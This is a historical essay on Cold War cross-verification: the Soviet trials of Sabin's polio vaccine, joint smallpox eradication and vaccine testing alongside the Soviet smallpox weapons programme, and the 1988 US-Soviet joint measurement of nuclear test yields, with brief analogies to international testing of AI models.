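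At least one warning did reach Sabin. In July 1958 George Dick, a virologist in Belfast, wrote to him that a child in Smorodintsev's trial had become paralysed. According to Dick, Smorodintsev thought the child, who had entered the orphanage five days before vaccination, might already have caught the virus by then. That was possible, but in the same period Smorodintsev was telling the health ministry that the vaccine was safe, and Smirnova suggests that officially recognising the case might have ended the trials.

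### Horstmann's inspection

American scientists knew little of this, but they had reasons for doubt. They could not see the Soviet medical records, and they wondered whether officials would report bad news. Some Soviet claims also went beyond the evidence. Science News reported that Soviet scientists called the vaccine "completely harmless" and saw no threat of reversion, although detailed study of reversion had barely begun. When an American questioned the reliability of the Soviet data at a conference in Washington, a Soviet delegate replied that people in his country loved their children as much as Americans did.

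John R. Paul, a polio expert at Yale, proposed a better answer when he recommended his colleague Horstmann as an inspector to both the WHO and Chumakov. The Soviet Union had returned to the WHO in 1957 after boycotting it for years, so the organisation could send an American on behalf of all its members. The inspection was formally external, although the inspector came from one of the two rivals.

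Horstmann travelled through Poland, Czechoslovakia and several Soviet republics from 26 August to 17 October 1959. She found no reason to doubt that the Soviet health services were tracking polio cases properly, and she judged the vaccine safe. She was more cautious about how well it worked, because many of the children had already had Salk's vaccine and too little time had passed to tell.

Horstmann argued that the figures could be trusted partly because the Soviet health service worked almost like an army, and could therefore run and monitor a programme of this size. This is a fair argument for the service's competence but not for its honesty, because a service disciplined enough to count every case could also conceal one. Nor could a visit of under eight weeks detect a harm that struck a few people in a million. She also left before the year's campaign was over, so the 15 million vaccinations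 that later accounts cite had not all been given by the time she left.

Soviet officials were divided over the trials. In December 1958 the health minister of the Russian republic, Sergei Kurashov, opposed holding them before the vaccine had been tested for safety. Chumakov complained that Kurashov had then got Moscow's health department to withdraw its consent. As late as October 1959, during Horstmann's tour, Chumakov and Smorodintsev were protesting about a letter that forbade use of the vaccine in the Russian republic. Smirnova traces the distrust partly to a batch of Salk's vaccine from Chumakov's institute, in which the state control laboratory had found live virus.

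Domokos Boda, a Hungarian paediatrician whom his government sent to Moscow to assess Sabin's vaccine, heard some Soviet virologists argue that, unlike Salk's, it must be dangerous because the Americans had not tested it on their own people. A few thought it was an American plot to destroy a generation of Soviet children. Boda and his colleagues recommended the vaccine anyway and kept quiet about the dispute. Hungary began vaccinating nationwide in December 1959, but it relied largely on other countries' trials, so its decision gave outsiders little independent confirmation.

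### The American licence

American regulators approved Salk's vaccine in two hours in 1955, but their committee on live vaccines met from 1958 until 1962, when Sabin's vaccine received its licence. According to a Hungarian colleague's memoir, Sabin blamed the delay on manufacturers who wanted to sell their stocks of Salk's vaccine first. He may have been partly right, but Vargha also points to the memory of the Cutter disaster and American unease about anything that resembled socialised medicine.

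Horstmann's endorsement helped to win acceptance in the United States, but regulators there also tested three competing sets of live strains for neurovirulence, the tendency to damage nerves. Stanley Plotkin, who had worked on one of the rival strains, says in the interview *Life in vaccine science* that Sabin's strains gave the best results and that this led to the licence. These tests did not depend on Soviet data, but they could not show what a live virus would do as it spread through a population. The Soviet trials were by far the largest source of evidence on that question.

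Czechoslovak scientists also vaccinated 140,000 children in 1958 and 1959, and after a national campaign in 1960 the country had no confirmed polio cases for two seasons. A WHO committee with members from East and West reviewed the evidence in 1960, and most members supported introducing live vaccines. The committee also reported that countries not using the vaccine were worried about its virus crossing their borders, and it asked neighbouring countries to coordinate their campaigns.

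The Soviet delegate's remark about loving children had some merit, because a government that gives a vaccine to most of its young people has every reason to want it to be safe. The scientists also shared the risk with their families. Chumakov's children and Smorodintsev's granddaughter took the vaccine before the trials or early in them, and Sabin gave it to his own family. This is good evidence that they believed in the vaccine but much weaker evidence that they were right, since Chumakov had also vaccinated his children from the disputed batch of Salk's vaccine and cited this in its defense. The first children in the Leningrad trials were orphans, who had no parents to object.

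The scientists showed their sincerity by vaccinating their own families, but this could not show whether Soviet doctors were able to find polio cases. Horstmann could judge that through her inspection. A Chinese laboratory testing an American AI model would have a stake comparable to the scientists' only if people in China were going to use that model.

### Blame and credit

Specialists at a meeting of the Soviet polio vaccination committee in August 1958 discussed whether the weakened virus could revert to a dangerous form, and the risks of using the vaccine in cities without sewers. Smorodintsev and Chumakov took personal responsibility for anything that might go wrong. Smirnova thinks a disaster could have cost them their freedom as well as their careers. Two months later, O. V. Baroyan, a scientist the authorities had assigned to help with the trials, wrote to the ministry proposing to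 limit them to 20,000 people in two relatively isolated cities.

Neither Vargha nor Smirnova describes any agreement between the two governments about liability. If the virus had reverted on a large scale, the Soviet Union could have blamed the American strains, and the virologists who suspected a plot would have taken this as proof. The Americans could have replied that manufacturing was at fault, since Chumakov's institute made the vaccine itself and had a poor record with Salk's vaccine. Investigators might have needed months to determine the cause, assuming either side had let them see its samples.

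Because the vaccine worked, the two sides argued about who deserved credit for it. In June 1959 the Soviet newspaper Izvestia blamed the "wolf laws of capitalism" for the lack of American trials and implied that Smorodintsev had created the vaccine. American newspapers reprinted the article. This was awkward for Sabin, who was born in the Russian Empire and might look like a source of Soviet propaganda. He cabled Smorodintsev and Chumakov to ask for a correction. Chumakov supported him, and the Soviet delegation apologised publicly at a WHO session.

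In 1967, a Soviet brochure again credited Chumakov and Smorodintsev with the method and left Sabin out. Smirnova points out that the Soviet trials had contributed so much that the Soviet Union had no need to exaggerate, but that describing this contribution honestly would have meant admitting to a risky experiment on its own citizens. Americans were also sensitive about credit. At a congressional hearing in 1961, the government's chief epidemiologist, Alexander Langmuir, insisted that all the questions had first been studied in the United States. Western histories later treated the vaccine as wholly American, while some Hungarians who grew up under communism still believe that Sabin was Russian.

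## Smallpox: eradicating the disease and keeping the last virus

In May 1958, the Soviet Union asked WHO to eradicate smallpox. The most common form of the disease killed about a third of the people who caught it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, after the United States and the Soviet Union had worked together on eradication for a decade. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a joint project of two Washington think-tanks, uses the campaign as its first case study of how the United States and China might collaborate.

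In the campaign to eradicate smallpox, the Soviet Union supplied most of the donated vaccine, the United States supplied money and specialists, and laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested the vaccine that manufacturers sent. Afterwards each superpower kept a stock of the virus, and there is strong evidence that the Soviet Union had been developing it as a weapon throughout the campaign.

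Much of what is known about the campaign comes from people who ran it. WHO's official history, *Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), was written by five people, including Donald Henderson and Isao Arita, successive heads of the programme; the Soviet official Ivan Ladnyi; and Frank Fenner, who chaired the commission that certified eradication. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, call the book a diplomatic exercise. Manela (2010), in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, checks parts of the story against American and WHO archives.

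### From the Soviet proposal to the vote of 1966

Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, based his proposal on cost. The Soviet Union had stopped smallpox from circulating at home by 1936, but hundreds of cases a year still arrived from neighbours such as Iran and Afghanistan, so it had to keep vaccinating. Every other country that had got rid of the disease would also have to keep vaccinating until the last country succeeded. Zhdanov offered 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survives heat far better than liquid vaccine. The official history records 25 million doses in all, delivered between 1960 and 1964, though Manela describes the 25 million as an annual gift.

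WHO's member states adopted the goal but gave it almost no money. The United States was backing a malaria campaign that did not involve the Soviet Union, and its delegates stayed silent on smallpox. For several years the smallpox programme had $100,000 to $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field. Still, India ran pilot projects in 1960 and 1961 and began a national campaign in 1962, and Peru and Venezuela had already eliminated the disease once. Bhattacharya and Campani object to histories that treat this period as one in which nothing happened.

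The United States came to support smallpox eradication in 1965. The malaria campaign was failing, the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted an inexpensive way to show goodwill. He announced that the United States would work with other countries to end smallpox by 1975.

His government was less keen to pay. In May 1966 WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, asked for $2.4 million for smallpox, which would raise the agency's budget by 16%. The United States and France proposed lower ceilings, and Britain wanted to spend no more than $1 million. The request needed a two-thirds majority and got it by a handful of votes, the narrowest margin for any budget in WHO's history, according to Manela. The superpowers had agreed on the aim, but it was mostly developing countries that pushed the funding through.

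### Who supplied what

Between 1958 and 1979 the Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion doses of vaccine directly to countries that had smallpox. It also gave WHO 298 million of the 465 million doses that the agency received between 1967 and 1984. Over the same periods, the United States gave 190 million doses directly to countries and 2.4 million to WHO.

Manela attributes nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses used in the campaign to the Soviet Union. This overstates the Soviet share, because donations alone came to about two billion doses and several countries also made their own vaccine. India alone produced about 600 million doses between 1972 and 1977, according to the official history's chapter *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*. The Soviet Union also sent about 700 million of its doses between 1961 and 1966, when WHO did not test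 vaccine that one government gave to another. The Soviet contribution was still far larger than anyone else's, and Henderson's first priority on taking over the programme was to make sure it continued.

American money was important but did not pay for most of the work. The United States put $25 million directly into the programme's account, on top of its large share of WHO's ordinary budget. According to a case study from Jones & Bartlett Learning, all international donors together contributed $98 million, and the countries with smallpox contributed $200 million. The Communicable Disease Center (CDC), the American public health agency, also sent staff to run a joint smallpox and measles campaign in about 20 countries of West and Central Africa.

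WHO directed the programme from Geneva with nine people. In *Smallpox*, an interview from 2008, Henderson says that the programme never had more than 150 international staff in the field and that the countries did the work themselves. More than 150,000 health workers took part, nearly all of them local. At first they tried to vaccinate everyone, but increasingly they looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people nearby. In eastern Nigeria, this targeted approach had nearly stopped the disease by June 1967, after teams had vaccinated only about 750,000 of 12 million inhabitants.

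Finding the outbreaks was the difficult part. One Indian state had been reporting about 500 cases a week when WHO and the Indian government organised a search of every house in late 1973, and the searchers found 10,000 cases. Horstmann had trusted the Soviet polio figures partly because a disciplined health service had collected them, but the Indian search shows that official counts can fall far short even when a government wants the disease gone.

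The two superpowers also shared the laboratory work. The CDC in Atlanta and the Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow analysed specimens that field staff sent in, so both governments had good reason to hold live smallpox virus.

### How Toronto and Bilthoven tested the vaccine

Smallpox vaccine contains vaccinia, a related and much milder virus. WHO required the dried vaccine to still have at least 100 million infectious units per millilitre after four weeks at 37 °C. Technicians measured this by putting diluted vaccine on the membranes of chick embryos and counting the pocks that grew.

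Before 1967 most manufacturers of smallpox vaccine tested it themselves. That year WHO sent questionnaires to 77 laboratories, and 59 replied. Of these, 31 reported that their last three batches had all been strong enough when fresh, but only 16 reported that all three were still strong enough after the heat test. WHO then arranged for two outside laboratories to do the testing. The Connaught Laboratories in Toronto served the Americas, and the National Institute of Public Health in Bilthoven, in the Netherlands, served the whole world.

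| Year | Batches tested | Share that met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 74 | 36% |
| 1968 | 136 | 54% |
| 1970 | 380 | 82% |
| 1972 | 311 | 77% |
| 1973 | 392 | 94% |
| 1976 | 213 | 95% |
| 1979 | 85 | 96% |

The producers chose which samples to send, and presumably sent good ones, so even the 36% figure may overstate the vaccine's quality in 1967. Fenner and colleagues estimate that at most 10% of the vaccine then in use in countries with smallpox met the standard. Quality later improved partly because weak producers dropped out. Ethiopia, Rwanda and Zaire stopped making vaccine after poor results, and the number of producers submitting batches fell from 32 in 1971 to ten in 1979. Many of the remaining producers also improved, with help from visiting consultants, a supply of good starting virus and a plain manual.

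The testers also had to make their results comparable. A manufacturer and Bilthoven sometimes got different results from the same batch, and one cause was the age of the eggs. Using embryos one day younger than the standard 12 days could make a vaccine look up to four times weaker. WHO therefore fixed the age of the egg and the size of the dose, and gave producers a reference vaccine of known strength to test alongside their own. Tests of AI models need similar agreement about method.

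Some of this was joint work. In March 1968 specialists from the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia met in Geneva, then toured the Moscow institute and Wyeth Laboratories in Philadelphia together and agreed on the manual. Only the Lister Institute in London, the world leader in freeze-dried vaccine, did not open its laboratory to the group. It sold the vaccine commercially and feared that a visit would reveal trade secrets, so it lent the group its head of vaccine production instead. An AI company might be tempted to do the same, because having an expert explain a method reveals less than opening the laboratory.

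### Faults in the Soviet vaccine

A few Soviet batches failed the tests before 1971, though Fenner and colleagues do not give the number. They report that the failures worried WHO and the donor government, and that the vaccine regularly met the standard after an intensive review. Some Swiss, American and Canadian batches also fell short at various times.

Henderson handled the matter privately. In a confidential memorandum of October 1968, which Manela found in WHO's archive, he told colleagues that problems with the Soviets could be solved quietly with time and persistence and "should not be openly discussed". He had reason to be careful, because no other country could have replaced the Soviet Union as a supplier, and Dmitry Venediktov, who led the Soviet delegation, had told him that Moscow could officially promise vaccine only one year at a time.

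The discretion worked in the sense that the vaccine improved and supplies continued. But a health ministry that had already used a weak batch needed to know so that it could vaccinate those people again, and under a quiet understanding between Geneva and Moscow it might not have found out. The official history, which Henderson and a Soviet official helped write, is still discreet twenty years later. The people running a shared AI testing scheme would also have to choose between discretion and disclosure whenever a major participant's model failed, and that model might already have hundreds of millions of users.

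### Did WHO choose an American to take the blame?

Henderson came from the CDC and ran the programme from 1966 to 1977. In *Smallpox*, he says that Candau strongly opposed the campaign and expected it to fail, as the malaria campaign was failing. By his account, Candau thought the Americans had talked the assembly into the campaign and wanted the United States to share the responsibility when it collapsed, so he asked for an American to run it, and for Henderson by name.

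Parts of this are well supported. Manela found American diplomatic cables from late 1965 in which senior WHO officials pressed for Henderson's appointment. He concludes that they wanted to distance themselves from the programme and thought that if the United States wanted smallpox gone, it should lead and pay. The American government kept paying Henderson's salary throughout. The Soviet Union at first objected to him, arguing that a Russian should lead a programme it had proposed, so his nationality clearly mattered to governments.

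The motive is much less certain. The cables show a request for an American, but an agency that simply wanted American money would also have made that request. The American delegation tried to cut the 1966 budget, not push it through, although it had publicised Johnson's pledge at the previous year's assembly. Arita, Henderson's successor, remembered Candau differently, as defending eradication before WHO's executive board in January 1966. Bhattacharya and Campani add that Candau flew to Washington to negotiate American support and proposed that WHO's regular budget cover at least 40% of the international cost.

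Henderson is not a neutral witness. He said that he took the post reluctantly, but an interview with his former superior at the CDC suggests that he wanted it and manoeuvred to get it. *A Pox on Smallpox*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, warns readers of his memoir not to expect a balanced account. Candau could have defended the programme in public while arranging for someone else to take the blame, as many agency heads would. WHO probably wanted the United States visibly committed, and spreading the blame may have been part of the reason, though Henderson is the main source for that motive.

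The programme succeeded, so the arrangement was never tested by failure. If the programme had failed, Washington could have blamed weak Soviet vaccine and Moscow could have blamed American management. Success caused less trouble than it had with polio because WHO could take the credit, which Manela thinks neither superpower would have conceded to the other.

### Certifying that the disease had gone

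To prove eradication, WHO had to show that smallpox was absent from every village in the world, including villages in countries with good reason to declare success early. It therefore required each country that had recently had smallpox to keep searching for at least two years after its last known case. A commission of specialists from other countries then examined the records and visited districts to look for missed cases. Fenner's Global Commission reviewed the results and declared in December 1979 that smallpox had been eradicated. The World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, accepted this in May 1980.

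WHO chose the commissioners, so they were more independent of the countries they visited than of the programme. But a stronger test soon followed when countries stopped vaccinating, because any surviving chain of infection would have spread among people with less and less protection. Nobody has found a natural case since 1977.

The commissions checked whether smallpox was still spreading from person to person. They did not look for secret laboratories, so a country could pass their inspection while keeping tons of virus in a military freezer.

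### Two laboratories keep the virus

The last person to die of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England. She fell ill in August 1978, after the disease had stopped spreading naturally. Her death strengthened WHO's case that the dozens of laboratories with samples should destroy them or hand them over. By 1984 the only declared stocks were at the CDC in Atlanta and the Moscow institute, the two laboratories that had analysed specimens for the campaign. Russia later moved its collection to Vector, a virology centre near Novosibirsk in Siberia, in 1993 according to the history website Not Even Past.

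WHO supervises both laboratories but does not own them. Since 1999 an international committee of advisers has reviewed every proposal for research on the live virus, and the laboratories report their work to it each year. Teams organised by WHO normally inspect the buildings, safety procedures and security of the stocks every two years, and WHO publishes their findings. Teams visited both sites in 2019. That September a gas explosion during repairs at Vector injured a worker. Russian officials said that no dangerous material had been in the room, and the foreign inspectors who had seen the building months earlier could at least judge whether that was likely.

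The outside inspectors can check only whether a declared laboratory is safe and whether its researchers are doing the approved work. They cannot search the rest of the country, and WHO has no way to take the virus from a government that breaks the rules.

### Why nobody has destroyed it

WHO's advisers have discussed destroying the stocks since 1986. Henderson recalls that eight members of a ten-person committee voted to destroy them immediately and two wanted to wait three years. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set a date of June 1999. It then postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it dropped the deadline. Further discussions in 2011, 2014 and 2019 produced no new date. The United States and Russia have opposed destruction for most of this period, despite the wishes of many countries that suffered from smallpox more recently.

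Those who want to keep the virus argue mainly that researchers need it live to develop better drugs and vaccines. *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, by Sandakhchiev, the long-serving director of Vector, takes this side. Opponents reply that the vaccine is made from a different virus, vaccinia, and that scientists have already sequenced the full smallpox genome. As *From Russia without love* explains, most people alive now have no immunity, so an escape could be catastrophic. Regulators have since approved two drugs against smallpox, which weakens the case for keeping the virus. But in 2017 a Canadian team built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail, so destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee that smallpox stayed extinct.

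Mistrust makes the decision harder, because even if both laboratories burned their samples before witnesses, neither government could be sure that the other had burned them all. A government could also keep samples without knowing it. In 2014 American government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom near Washington, decades after the United States had declared Atlanta its only stock. Henderson accepted that nobody could rule out hidden samples, but he still wanted the declared stocks destroyed, and proposed making it a crime against humanity to keep the virus afterwards. That might deter a scientist, but it would do little to reassure a government that believed its rival had a military programme.

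### The Soviet smallpox weapon

Manela mentions in just one sentence that the Soviet Union secretly developed smallpox as a weapon while it collaborated on eradication. He relies mainly on Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and published his memoir, *Biohazard*, in 1999. According to Alibek, the Soviet military kept about 20 tons of smallpox preparation ready for use, and by 1990 Vector was developing ways to produce the virus on a larger scale. Russia later moved its official stock of the virus to Vector.

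Alibek is a strong witness for the late 1980s, when he held a senior post with direct responsibility for Vector, but a weaker one for the 1960s and 1970s, when the eradication campaign was running and he was either not yet in the organisation or still junior. He also had a book to sell and a new career as a biodefence consultant, and no outsider has confirmed the figure of 20 tons.

Other evidence supports his basic claim. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had run an illegal biological weapons programme. When British and American inspectors visited Vector in January 1991, a staff member told them that people there worked with smallpox virus, but the managers denied it. At that time the only declared Soviet stock was in Moscow. The Soviet Union therefore almost certainly worked on smallpox weapons, at least in the programme's last years. It is less clear when it started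 and how much it made.

The best evidence for an earlier date is an outbreak in 1971 in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. Ten people caught smallpox, and three who had never been vaccinated died. The first to fall ill was a young woman who had just returned from a research cruise. Soviet doctors closed the town, vaccinated nearly 50,000 people and wrote a secret report, which American researchers published in 2002. WHO's rules required governments to report every case of smallpox, but the Soviet Union did not report these.

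The cause remains in dispute. The ship had sailed near Vozrozhdeniya Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons in the open air. Pyotr Burgasov, who had been the Soviet Union's chief public health doctor, told a Moscow newspaper in 2001 that an explosion of 400 grams of smallpox preparation on the island had infected the woman. He had nothing obvious to gain by saying so, but he was recalling events thirty years old, and no record of the test has been found. The original report suggested that she caught the disease ashore, perhaps from somebody who had come from Afghanistan, but she later said that she had not left the ship. A weapons test is the likelier explanation but is far from proven, whereas the Soviet doctors' own report documents the outbreak and its concealment.

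If the explanation is right, the government that had proposed eradication was spraying the virus into the air in the campaign's fifth year. This did not break the Biological Weapons Convention, which only opened for signature in 1972, but it could have restarted the disease in a cleared region. The government did not report the incident through the established channel, because a truthful report might have exposed the island.

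The shared work was unlikely to uncover any of this. Bilthoven's tests measured the strength of a vaccine made from a different virus. The Americans who toured the Moscow institute in 1968 saw a civilian production line, and the military laboratories were elsewhere. Even the specimens from the field could serve either purpose, since a laboratory that studies the most dangerous strains to track an epidemic also learns which would make the best weapon. A joint programme to test commercial AI models would be similarly unlikely to uncover military work, and could be run honestly while a defence ministry trained other models.

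The campaign also increased the value of the weapon, because the world stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone. This does not mean the Soviet doctors were insincere. Most of them probably knew nothing about the military work, and the vaccine they sent saved many lives. Henderson, who had worked closely with Soviet health officials for eleven years, still described the collaboration in 1998 as having had only one real failure, Ladnyi's refusal to let the final report quote the dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. By the time of *From Russia without love*, he was saying that the Russians had undermined the whole effort.

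## Nuclear test monitoring: measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side judged the other's tests mainly by the seismic waves that reached instruments outside the other's territory. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. But American analysts estimated the yield, or explosive power, of Soviet tests with a formula based largely on tests in Nevada. The rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves much better, so the formula overestimated Soviet yields.

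In 1988 the two governments addressed the dispute by jointly measuring one explosion at each country's test site. This was cross-testing, as with the polio vaccine, except that each side wanted to hide the design of its own weapon.

### The treaty and the accusation

Negotiators wrote the treaty in about three weeks, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a recollection from the Soviet side. They printed the final text with a blank for the limit, and President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the number in Moscow. The Soviet weapons and defence ministries had pressed for a limit high enough to allow fairly powerful tests. The number was probably based more on politics than on what seismologists could measure.

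A protocol to the treaty required each side to give the other geological data about its test sites and the yields of two calibration shots (explosions of known yield) from each distinct testing area. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains that this did not help because the exchange would start only after ratification, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. Even after ratification, neither side would have had an independent way to confirm the yields the other declared.

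Both governments said they would respect the limit anyway. In March 1987 President Ronald Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

### Reading a Soviet test on the Nevada curve

An underground explosion sends out P waves, compression waves that travel deep through the Earth. Seismologists convert the size of these waves into a magnitude, m, which rises with the logarithm of the yield:

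m = a + b log Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b sets how quickly magnitude grows with yield. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield.

Both constants depend on the local geology. Under Nevada, where the Earth's crust is still deforming, the deep rock is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy in the waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that absorbs far less. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these relations for well-buried tests in hard rock:

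- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y
- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

A Soviet test exactly at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have had a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 log 150, or 6.08. An analyst who put that reading into the Nevada formula, 6.08 = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, would have calculated a yield of about 470 kilotons, three times the true figure. An American test of 150 kilotons in Nevada would have had a magnitude of only 5.68.

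The size of the error depends on the constants used. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives a slightly different pair of formulas, which would make the same legal test appear to be about 420 kilotons. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said that some Soviet tests had appeared to be as large as 400 kilotons by the criteria in use when the treaty was agreed. Under either pair of formulas, a test that appeared that large could have been legal.

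Analysts can allow for the geology by subtracting a correction from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. The table shows several corrections applied to the same 150-kiloton test, using the constants from Khalturin and colleagues.

| Correction | Who used or proposed it | Apparent yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | US government before 1977 | 470 kt |
| 0.20 | US government from 1977 | 260 kt |
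| 0.35 | Calculations in the Office of Technology Assessment's study | 170 kt |
| 0.40 | Minimum supported by the evidence in 1977, according to Evernden and Marsh | 150 kt |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's estimate for Semipalatinsk | 130 kt |

Evernden and Marsh (1987) say in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* that officials chose the correction of 0.2 by "bureaucratic fiat" and never explained why. Jack Evernden had helped to demonstrate the difference between the sites in the early 1970s, so he was defending his own work. But government panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction too, and the government raised it several times over the following decade.

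Critics of the treaty objected to making any correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complains that the Carter administration introduced one in 1977 to avoid confronting Moscow, and that tests once estimated at 300 kilotons then passed as legal. The arithmetic is roughly right, since subtracting 0.2 from the magnitude reduces 300 kilotons to about 170, which was over the 150-kiloton limit but well within the measurement error of the time. The correction was convenient for an administration that wanted arms control, but the geology justified an even larger one.

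Surface waves provided a good check because they largely avoid the hot rock deep under Nevada, so one formula works for hard rock almost anywhere. Evernden and Marsh compared yields from P waves and surface waves for 33 Soviet tests. Without a correction, the P-wave yields read from the Nevada curve were three to four times as large as the surface-wave yields. A correction of 0.45 brought the two sets of results for Semipalatinsk close together.

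Even with the 0.45 correction, Evernden and Marsh estimated that the largest Semipalatinsk tests averaged about 175 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. They thought that small errors in the curves might explain the excess, or that the tests might have been slightly over the limit. Calculations reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, which combine P waves with surface waves where possible, give an average of almost exactly 150 kilotons for the six largest. By some methods, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit, but so did about as many American tests.

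Some scatter is unavoidable. If a country tests repeatedly at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the readings will be above that figure. A cheat cannot exploit this random error, because nobody can predict which way it will go, and every illegal test adds to the risk of a reading that is clearly over the limit. Misjudged geology is more serious because it distorts every reading in the same direction, so averaging more readings with the same wrong formula does not help. This error can make an honest state look like a habitual cheat or, if analysts overcorrect, hide real cheating.

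The US government also kept its own constants secret, so Soviet officials could deny the charge but could not redo the official American calculation and show where it went wrong.

### An environmental group's seismometers

While the governments argued, a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), got instruments close to the Soviet test site. In May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for three seismic stations around Semipalatinsk and three in the United States. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reports that university researchers from California, Nevada and Colorado set up the first station on 9 July. This station, at Karkaralinsk, became the Americans' main base.

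The Soviet Union had a political reason to agree. It had stopped testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same, while the Reagan administration argued that nobody could reliably verify a complete ban. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), a leading Soviet scientist told reporters that the project was meant to convince sceptics that instruments inside the country could verify a ban. The Americans involved hoped to prove the same point.

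Scientists from both countries jointly operated the equipment. A status report by the NRDC (1986) describes plans for a computer network that would link all six stations with laboratories and offices in both countries, so that the two teams could share the recordings.

In September 1987 they set off three chemical explosions of known size. Khalturin and colleagues list two nine-ton shots, with magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, and a 20-ton shot that reached only 2.7. The larger charge produced a weaker signal because it blew out through the surface, leaving less energy to travel through the rock. Seismologists therefore needed to know how a charge was buried as well as what kind of rock lay beneath it. The American counterpart was a ten-ton explosion under Nevada's Black Rock Desert in April 1988.

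The stations gave Western scientists some of their first recordings from close to the Soviet site, and showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments there. They could not settle the argument about yields. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it had the American equipment switched off during the tests. Seismologists learned a good deal about the rock from small chemical explosions, but to calibrate readings near 150 kilotons they needed a nuclear explosion of about that size and a separate measurement of its yield.

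### The joint experiment of 1988

American and Soviet weapons scientists met in Geneva in 1987 to help their diplomats with a treaty on nuclear testing, and the two sides decided to try out their measurement methods on real explosions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* describes the resulting Joint Verification Experiment as the first chance for scientists from the rival weapons laboratories to work together.

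Each country exploded one of its own devices at its own site, and teams from both countries measured the yield there. The American test, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet test followed near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show the US Air Force loading 130,000 pounds of measuring equipment for Semipalatinsk, including an 11-ton recording container.

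The American team used a method called CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave close to the bomb:

1. A crew drills a second hole parallel to the one that contains the bomb, and lowers an electrical cable into it.
2. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable and short-circuits it, so the working part of the cable gets shorter as the wave advances.
3. Instruments at the surface record how quickly this happens, which gives the speed of the shock wave.
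4. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the surrounding rock, since a larger explosion drives a faster wave.

The Soviet team used its own equipment to measure the shock wave. Both countries also recorded the explosions on seismometers, so they could compare a distant reading with one taken beside the bomb.

Each side had to let the other's specialists work near a live nuclear device without revealing how it was built. Chemical analysis of the radioactive debris would have given the most accurate yield, to within about 10%, but it could have exposed details of the weapon's design. Measuring the shock wave with a cable near the bomb reveals much less, but the cable can still pick up an electrical pulse from the first instants of the explosion, which contains sensitive information. The two governments' later rules for these measurements therefore allowed the host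 to block this part of the signal. They also required the visitors to bring two identical sets of equipment, so the host could choose one for the test and examine the other for hidden sensors.

The seismic estimate of the Soviet explosion's yield agreed well with the measurements at the site. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from distant recordings. They used curves that seismologists had worked out before the experiment, so nobody had adjusted them to fit the result. The uncorrected Nevada formula would put a 113-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk at about 360 kilotons.

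The governments wanted to prove different things, since Washington wanted to use CORRTEX at every Soviet test above 50 kilotons and Moscow preferred to rely on seismology. On the day of the second explosion, Reagan said in a statement that the experiments had proved CORRTEX effective and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The Office of Technology Assessment had already pointed out that seismology would be about as accurate as CORRTEX once analysts had calibrated the Soviet site. Both methods would then measure yield to within a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 150 kilotons would mean a true yield between about 115 and 195 kilotons. Seismology also would not need foreign crews at every test.

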